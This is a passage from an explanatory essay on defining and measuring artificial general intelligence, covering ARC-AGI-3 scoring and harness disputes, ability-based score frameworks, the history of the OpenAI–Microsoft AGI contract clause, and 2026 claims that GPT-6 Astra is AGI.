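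ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes practice less useful. It consists of 135 small games. The foundation has published only 25 of them, and the rest work differently. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there.

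For each level that an AI completes, the foundation calculates a score by dividing the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squaring the result. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 per cent and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. An AI that beats the human figure gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that completes three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent, while an AI that completes all five but needs twice as many actions as a person scores only 25 per cent. An employer would usually prefer the second AI, but the first scores higher because the formula measures how efficiently a system learns rather than whether it completes the task.

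Efficiency here covers only actions in the game. The foundation recognises that time and computation are resources too, but a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. The foundation also reports that people can solve all the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. Six or more completed many of the games, but an ordinary person might well fail at others.

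At the launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Most of the argument since then has been about the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and keeps track of what it has done. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the published games and then tried them on others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that such results reflect the intelligence of the harness's designers and excluded specially built harnesses from its official ranking.

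OpenAI complained instead that the official set-up discarded its model's reasoning after every move, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent that way. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the same model scored 38.3 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are fair if testers report the settings and the cost, but that a harness made for the benchmark is not. This rule is sensible, because a person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly, but it means that a score describes a model together with its set-up. GPT-6 Astra's September results also differed because of the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per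 cent with one that preserves the model's reasoning.

The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and does not treat any one version as the final goal. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, traces how each version addressed limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed. Revising the test in this way answers the objection that puzzles and small games cover only a fraction of what people can learn. A low score on a task that people find easy is good evidence that a machine is not yet general. If the machine scores well, the testers no longer have that evidence and must look for another such task.

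### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues designed their grid of performance and generality as a classification, not a test. A general system is "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th. Some papers call the 99th-percentile level "virtuoso", including *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which uses the grid to plan a route from "emerging" to "expert" AGI.

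A scale with several steps has an advantage over a yes-or-no definition because people who disagree about what AGI means can still agree that a system has passed the 50th percentile on some range of tasks, and can discuss what that implies for safety or employment.

The grid is hard to apply because it refers to "most cognitive tasks" without listing the tasks or defining "most". Suppose a tester chooses ten tasks, and a system reaches the 95th percentile on six but only the 20th on the other four. The system is an expert AGI if "most" means six out of ten, but only "emerging", two levels lower, if it means eight. A different list of tasks could also change the rating. The tester would also need results from a sample of skilled adults for each task, and for many kinds of work nobody has collected them.

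Sources differ on where the grid places existing models. Aguilera Briones reports that it puts leading language models at "emerging AGI", while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports the placement as "competent" narrow AI. A model can fit both descriptions, the first for its work across all subjects and the second for the few things it does well, so any claim that a model has reached a certain level should specify the range of tasks.

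Google has responded by working on which abilities to test. Burnell and colleagues complained that the lack of empirical grounding made it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to respond to it. They list ten mental abilities, which gives testers a more definite range to cover, and present the list as a follow-up to the levels. It does not specify how much a strength in one ability should make up for a weakness in another.

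### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues offer both a list of abilities and a rule for combining them. They took the list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists, which rests on more than a century of research into how people's results on different mental tests go together. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning come below it, and under these are narrow ones such as remembering the gist of a story. Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10 points. A machine with 100 points is an AGI. They published these scores in October 2025:

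| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

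Many of the tasks are easy for people. One general knowledge question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. To test memory storage, a tester might tell the system a story and ask about it later, or check whether it still follows a user's preferences in a new session. The retrieval tests include checking whether the system makes things up. Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and left testers to assess them by hand with the best material available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but easier for two testers to disagree.

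GPT-5's scores total 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). Both models are now old, so the totals are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proved new theorems could not score any higher there. This limit is deliberate, since the standard is a well-educated adult rather than the best mathematician, but it means that the total will not reflect some of the most impressive progress in AI.

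Adding up the points implies that a strength can make up for any weakness. GPT-5 could not store long-term memories at all, but full marks for mathematics, reading and writing hid this in the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that mental abilities depend on one another. People use working memory to reason, for instance, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part.

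A geometric mean penalizes low scores more than an arithmetic mean does. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, each expressed as a fraction of full marks. For GPT-5 the product is 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3, which is zero because one score is zero. GPT-5 therefore gets 0 out of 100 instead of 57 from the same ten scores.

A score of zero doesn't summarize GPT-5 fairly either. If the model had scored 3 points for storing memories, its total would have risen only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to 54. A measure that changes so much after a modest improvement is not much use for tracking progress.

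Fourati therefore uses a whole family of averages, with an exponent p that determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. To find the average for a given p, one raises each score to the power p, takes the ordinary mean of the results and then takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores still more. The coherence-based score is the average of all these results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24 per cent. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5, not 57.)

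These figures depend partly on how the calculation treats zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, and so reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 where the true value is 0. With the scores in the table, a replacement value of one thousandth would give 31, and one billionth would give 8. The combined score includes the geometric mean and the averages close to it, so it also depends partly on this arbitrary value, as well as on the choice of the range from −1 to 1.

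In support of the new measure, Fourati notes that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence because the new measure and the benchmark test different things, so there is no particular reason for their percentages to match, and because GPT-5.6 later scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

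Fourati's criticism is still a sound warning against quoting the total alone. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet it by publishing all ten scores, calling the profile "jagged" and singling out long-term memory as a critical weakness. The dispute matters less for the question of whether AGI has arrived, because all of these averages give 100 to a machine with full marks in every ability and to no other. They differ only in how far below 100 they place the rest.

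### Whether human test theory carries over to machines

Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that ordinary intelligence tests, though valid for people, may not be valid for computers. A psychologist testing a person can safely assume that the person is not merely a collection of procedures for answering typical test questions. A program could consist only of such procedures and get a respectable IQ while being almost useless for anything else.

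Krakauer examined the statistical side of the problem. In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to a pattern in test results in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people. Psychologists disagree about whether this factor corresponds to anything in the mind or is only a convenient summary of many overlapping processes.

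Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, much more than it does in people. By this standard, the models had a great deal of general intelligence.

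Krakauer acknowledges less exciting explanations. People who take a test are a sample from a population, whereas AI models are a series of products, each designed to improve on the last. Later models do better than early ones at everything, which by itself makes the scores rise together. The models also learn from much the same text, and developers work to improve their results on the same well-known benchmarks.

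The pattern seemed to weaken when Krakauer divided the models by date and used four benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months and 64 per cent after that, when models built for step-by-step reasoning appeared. He suggests that models have begun to specialise, but the last figure comes from only four models, and he calls such results provisional. In an earlier study that he cites, Ilić and Gignac found a figure of 66 per cent across 591 models, so 64 per cent may be normal and 92 per cent unusually high.

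Testers should not infer one of a machine's abilities from another, as they often can with people. People who reason well also tend to have good memories, but GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning and zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right to test each ability separately, but a theory of human intelligence does not guarantee that their ten categories are the ones that matter most in a machine.

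### What a definition must declare

All these measures involve decisions that their headline scores do not show. Aguilera Briones has proposed a procedure for making such decisions explicit before anyone uses a definition to settle whether AGI exists. The procedure rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria and deliberately gives no overall score.

The first criterion is that a definition must lead to a test that a machine could fail and whose result competent testers would agree on. Second, the definition must fix the range of tasks in advance or require the machine to cope with tasks nobody prepared it for, so that a company can't choose the tasks after seeing what its product does well. Third, it should say whether the machine has to set its own goals, though either answer is acceptable. Fourth, it needs a clear standard of comparison, since "better than a human" means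 little unless the definition specifies which human and which task. Finally, any later change to the test should leave older results intelligible and not apply retroactively.

OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as machines that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, gets "partial" on all five criteria. For example, it uses human workers as the standard but does not specify which occupations count or how good, cheap and unsupervised the machine's work must be. The mark for autonomy seems a little harsh, because the charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, although it does not specify how autonomous.

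ARC-AGI-3 shows why the last criterion matters. In March 2026 the foundation announced that its official ranking would not use a harness. By September it was publishing two scores for the same model, each from a different harness. It labelled both and gave the costs, so readers can still compare the results with earlier ones. But anyone who had written "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" into a law or a bet in the spring would now have to argue about which score counts.

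Aguilera Briones adds an audit of the people behind a definition. It records who wrote the definition, who gains if a machine meets it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. The audit produces no score, since an author's interest in a definition does not by itself make it wrong, but the information is useful to a government considering adopting the definition. For instance, Google DeepMind staff wrote the levels of AGI, and Google sells models that the levels classify.

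The five criteria are suited to deciding in public whether a machine qualifies as AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts that other purposes call for other standards. Forecasters may prefer a definition that follows a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor legal rule. A regulator who wants early warning of danger may accept one that sometimes triggers an alarm too soon. Two companies that tie their rights to the arrival of AGI have less room for error, because they need a yes or no that both will accept.

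## The contract clause on artificial general intelligence between OpenAI and Microsoft

From July 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold products built on its models, so a lot of money depended on a term that nobody had defined precisely. The companies revised the arrangement in 2023 and 2025, each time changing how to decide whether a machine was AGI or what would happen if it was, before dropping it.

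### The definition in OpenAI's Charter

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter is a statement of principles, not a test, but in it OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI left the details to later agreements.

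Anyone applying the definition would first need to decide what "most" refers to. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do physical jobs such as building and nursing for $30,000 a year, and 40 do office jobs for $60,000. A machine that outperforms all the office workers can do 40 per cent of the jobs, but those jobs pay 57 per cent of the wages ($2.4 million out of $4.2 million). The machine is AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to jobs.

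The value of work also changes once machines can do it. If competition from the machine halved office pay, office jobs would account for 40 per cent of wages ($1.2 million out of $3 million), and the same machine would no longer qualify. A workable test would therefore have to specify which year's wages to use.

"Highly autonomous" is just as open to interpretation. It could include or exclude a system that drafts contracts better than any lawyer but needs a lawyer to assign each one and approve the result.

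OpenAI has also used looser wording. The mission statement in its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Read literally, this description would include Deep Blue, which outperformed humans at chess. OpenAI's lawyers were summarising its mission and probably did not intend the phrase as a test, but it shows that the company varied the definition freely when nothing depended on the exact words.

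### The 2019 agreement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion, in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's board had the right to decide whether AGI had arrived. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Willison describes a harsher rule, under which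 Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void.

The text of the contract stayed private until the spring of 2026, when it became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

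The companies had copied the Charter's definition almost word for word, but changed "systems" to "a system". If OpenAI had built a separate program for each profession, Microsoft could have argued that no single program outperformed humans at most work. The companies may have made this change only for grammatical reasons, but a court would have had to consider it.

Microsoft accepted these terms largely because it did not expect them to matter. The Information, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Emails in the court record support this. In one from early 2018, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had not seen "any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Competition with Google changed Microsoft's mind about investing. Kevin Scott,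 its chief technology officer, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind in training models. A licence to OpenAI's next few models would help with that problem whether or not OpenAI eventually built AGI.

Because the definition was so open, the right to apply it mattered more than its wording. In theory OpenAI had good reason to declare AGI, since a declaration would have returned control of its most valuable technology, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computers. Microsoft had also provided 85 per cent of the capital from outside partners, which gave it an effective veto over mergers, payments to investors and changes to the company's structure. If the board had declared AGI on weak evidence, it would still have had to deal with the partner it had just shut out. Microsoft had strong reason to deny that AGI had arrived but, as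 far as the published accounts show, no formal say in the decision.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial condition for AGI the year before. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. OpenAI put those profits at about $100 billion in documents it had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the condition as an addition to the old definition, so AGI systems would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

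Willison asked whether AGI now meant any system capable of generating $100 billion in profit. But the reported wording, "only when", makes the profits necessary, not sufficient. A program that only designed drugs could have earned OpenAI $100 billion and met the financial condition without being AGI.

The figure came from OpenAI's finances, not from research on intelligence. OpenAI capped investors' returns, and $100 billion was roughly what it would owe its earliest investors once they had all reached their caps. According to GeekWire's report of the trial, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo in January 2023 that projected a return to Microsoft of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote provided for an increase of 20 per cent a year from 2025. If that increase applied to the cap, and the AGI test followed the cap, the threshold would have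 doubled in about four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), regardless of what AI systems could do.

Microsoft's main risk under the 2019 terms was that OpenAI would declare AGI and withdraw the technology before Microsoft had got its money back. Tying the declaration to investors' maximum profits greatly reduced that risk. Profits are also easier to verify, because accounting has rules that both sides and a court would recognise, while no profession has agreed rules for deciding whether a machine outperforms humans at most work.

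Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on much besides the machine. Suppose two companies own identical systems. One has no competitors and charges high prices, while the other faces five rivals with equally good systems and barely covers its costs. Only the first could reach $100 billion in profit. A company could also make a system more profitable by finding cheaper chips, without improving what it can do.

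The $100 billion profit threshold was a less precise trigger than it appears, because it reportedly depended on the *ability* to generate profits, which someone would have had to forecast. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, while Microsoft's access to its technology ran through 2030. If only profits already earned counted, OpenAI would have had almost no chance of reaching $100 billion before the licence ran out. If a forecast was enough, OpenAI could have presented an optimistic one and Microsoft a pessimistic one, and the two companies would have been disputing the future of the software market rather than whether OpenAI had built AGI.

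### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year, and the change required Microsoft's consent. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position to renegotiate the AGI clause.

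OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms on 28 October. It could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft had apparently won significant concessions, including a 27 per cent stake worth about $135 billion.

A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through 2030, and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service Azure, also lasted only until AGI.

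OpenAI therefore had a direct financial incentive to declare AGI. Its 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share at 20 per cent. If the share applied to all of that revenue, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI around $4 billion a year, and more as revenue grew.

Microsoft had the opposite incentive, though its new stake in OpenAI weakened that incentive slightly. For every dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar of income but, as a part-owner, gained about 27 cents of the saving. A declaration of AGI would also have lifted the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use to develop its own AGI with OpenAI's technology. But those limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so lifting them would hardly have made up for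 the lost payments.

With incentives this far apart, an outside panel was sensible, but it could not have declared AGI unless OpenAI acted first. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for publishing no clear definition, no criteria for the panel and no information about its members, and concluded that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. That conclusion goes too far if the panel was as independent as OpenAI promised. But independent experts can still disagree about what "most economically valuable work" means, and whoever chose the panel could have guessed its decision from what its members had already written about AGI.

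The contract did define AGI, though perhaps not clearly. On 27 February 2026, the day it announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. The statement did not include the definition, so readers could not tell whether it was the 2019 wording, the 2023 profit condition or something else. The profit condition would at least have needed revision, because its $100 billion figure was the sum of caps on returns, and the 2025 restructuring had removed Microsoft's caps.

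Amazon was one of the new partners. Press reports in February 2026 said that part of its investment depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. If so, reaching AGI would have brought in money under one contract and stopped payments under another, giving OpenAI two reasons to declare it. The definition of AGI mattered less, however, because OpenAI could also meet Amazon's condition by going public, which is easy to verify.

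### What the executives said in public

While OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating over AGI, the heads of both companies were dismissive of it. In a podcast in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the industry claiming an AGI milestone for itself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single moment and now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". In August Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term". That autumn Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant when the time came instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

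The Decoder calls it ironic that the same people made AGI central to a contract worth billions. Self-interest could easily explain Nadella's remark, since a declaration of AGI could only have cost Microsoft money at the time. It explains Altman's less well, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration. Both men may have meant what they said. The contract dated from 2019, and if they had since come to find the term useless, they had good reason to want it removed.

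However, OpenAI's view of AGI as one point in a series was incompatible with how the clause worked. If systems improve gradually, no particular day stands out as the day AGI arrives. The contract required such a day because Microsoft's revenue share would either continue or stop.

### The end of the clause

The companies abandoned the arrangement on 27 April 2026. In its announcement, Microsoft (2026) did not mention AGI. It stated that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* likewise reported that the companies had dropped it. This is how the terms changed:

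| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
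| Clouds through which OpenAI may sell its models to developers | Azure only, until AGI | Any |

OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI. In exchange, it got a cap on those payments, which The Information put at $38 billion, and the right to sell its products through any cloud provider. At a rate of 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, but its income from OpenAI no longer depended on whether AGI was declared. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Amazon also benefited, and GeekWire reports that its cloud division quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models.

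The two companies no longer had a contractual reason to argue over whether AGI existed. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that Astra might be AGI did not change what the company owed Microsoft.

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in the same week as the April announcement and might have produced a legal interpretation of AGI. The term was central to Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. But The Information's article on AGI's place in the trial reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. She told the jury that it was not "a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial made the contract's definition of AGI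 public, but the verdict did not settle what a machine would have to do to meet it.

OpenAI meanwhile gave AGI a smaller part in its own statements. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the Charter with principles Altman published in April 2026, which deal more with the present and with who holds power over AI. OpenAI still uses the term in *Our principles*, where it says it expects to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems.

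### Whether the vagueness was in good faith

Contracts often contain vague terms that neither side intends to exploit. A merger agreement may let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change", for example, because the lawyers cannot list every disaster in advance. Spending months in 2019 defining a machine that Microsoft did not expect to see would have been a waste of time. But courts have interpreted "material adverse change" in many disputes, so companies have some idea of how a judge will read it. No court had interpreted "AGI", so OpenAI and Microsoft had much less guidance if they disagreed.

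There is also evidence that OpenAI originally had a public purpose in excluding AGI from what it sold. In its Charter it promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and a licence covering AGI could have given one company such power. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a draft investment agreement from August 2018, almost a year before Microsoft invested its first billion dollars. In the draft, OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. The warning was in a large purple box at the top of the page, which suggests that OpenAI cared about more than raising capital.

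In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, questioned the related promise to limit investors' profits. She pointed out that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". Her criticism concerned only the cap, but the reported 2023 test tied the AGI clause to it. Under that test, OpenAI could declare AGI only when its systems were able to earn enough to pay investors their maximum return, so the public would benefit from the exclusion only after Microsoft was in a position to collect almost everything it could have hoped for.

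The later changes also favoured Microsoft on the point that had mattered most in 2019. The reported profit condition dates from the year Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and the panel came from a restructuring that needed Microsoft's approval. OpenAI gave up in stages its power to withhold AGI from a single company, as part of larger deals over money, computing and control. This is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to trade away a safeguard, but not that it was insincere when it adopted the safeguard.

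The history of the clause gives only limited support to the wider argument that companies keep talking about AGI because the term is profitable. Leaving AGI vague helped the companies sign their first agreement, since they did not have to settle a question that might have divided them. After that, the vagueness was mostly a liability. Microsoft risked losing technology it had built its products on, and OpenAI did not know how long it would have to share its revenue. Both made concessions in 2026 to end the uncertainty. A vague idea of AGI may still help a company attract investors or influence governments, but a contract between two companies is poor evidence about those uses.

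## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after it and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Neither man named a definition or a test, so others had to work out which definitions Astra might satisfy.

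### Earlier claims that AGI existed

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave the model unfamiliar problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early but incomplete AGI. They also listed what it lacked, including long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. The paper had no effect on Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, because under that contract only OpenAI's board could declare AGI.

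Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI already existed, and they left out the word "incomplete." Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that predicting the next word of a text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, even though the task looks narrow. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to almost anything else. Human abilities don't depend on language in this way, since people can lose their language after brain damage and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly. If he is right, Astra is not the first AGI, though it is better than its predecessors.

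Huang made his first claim in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked how far away AGI was, and defined it as an AI that could start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*. He imagined an AI agent creating an app that became an instant success and faded after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His example involves starting a company but hardly running one, so it falls short even of Fridman's definition. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, pointed out that recent research papers had reached the opposite conclusion.

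Others also made such claims that spring. A heading in TheZvi's newsletter *AI #161 Part 1* reads "First person to use term AGI says we have AGI", presumably a reference to Gubrud. Brockman was more cautious then. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come within a couple of years.

### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

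Brockman's remarks in September varied in strength. He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he also told reporters people might one day decide AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model, and left users to judge for themselves. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this answer as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

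OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing one, as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that AI can only simulate facets of human behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* contrasts his caution with Huang's certainty. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored about as well as Astra on a widely used index of benchmarks and still held first place. If Astra's general ability makes it AGI, the same is probably true of Fable.

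According to Free Press Journal, Huang used his post on X to congratulate OpenAI, credit Nvidia's hardware and mention that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would soon come online. He has an obvious interest in people believing that his chips produce AGI. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* adds that he had recently said AGI did not matter. He could still be right, but his word alone is poor evidence that AGI has arrived.

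Investors barely reacted to the claim. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' view that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow. But this tests only whether investors expect rapid growth, and a machine could meet a definition of AGI and still take years to change the economy.

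### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize tested the model in two ways. With its Standard harness, Astra could write notes and carry them from one move to the next, but it lost the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter kept that reasoning, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condensed the record of a long game so that Astra could go on using it. The headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different settings for how much the model reasons. These are the scores at four settings, with the total costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

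| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter, but without it more reasoning helped a lot and also saved money, because Astra needed fewer moves. This suggests that Astra could work out the games but wasted moves, or got stuck, when it had to reconstruct its earlier thinking from notes. The lower score does not show how many games Astra failed to finish. Since the scoring formula squares the ratio of human to machine actions, a model that completed every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human standard would also get about 63 per cent.

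Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use the adapter. That is a good reason not to rank companies by the 99.9 per cent score, but a weaker objection to judging Astra by it, because customers would not normally want a model to discard its reasoning after every step, and the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, contains no hints about the games. Chollet had already accepted general-purpose settings of this kind in July, when The Decoder reported his dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

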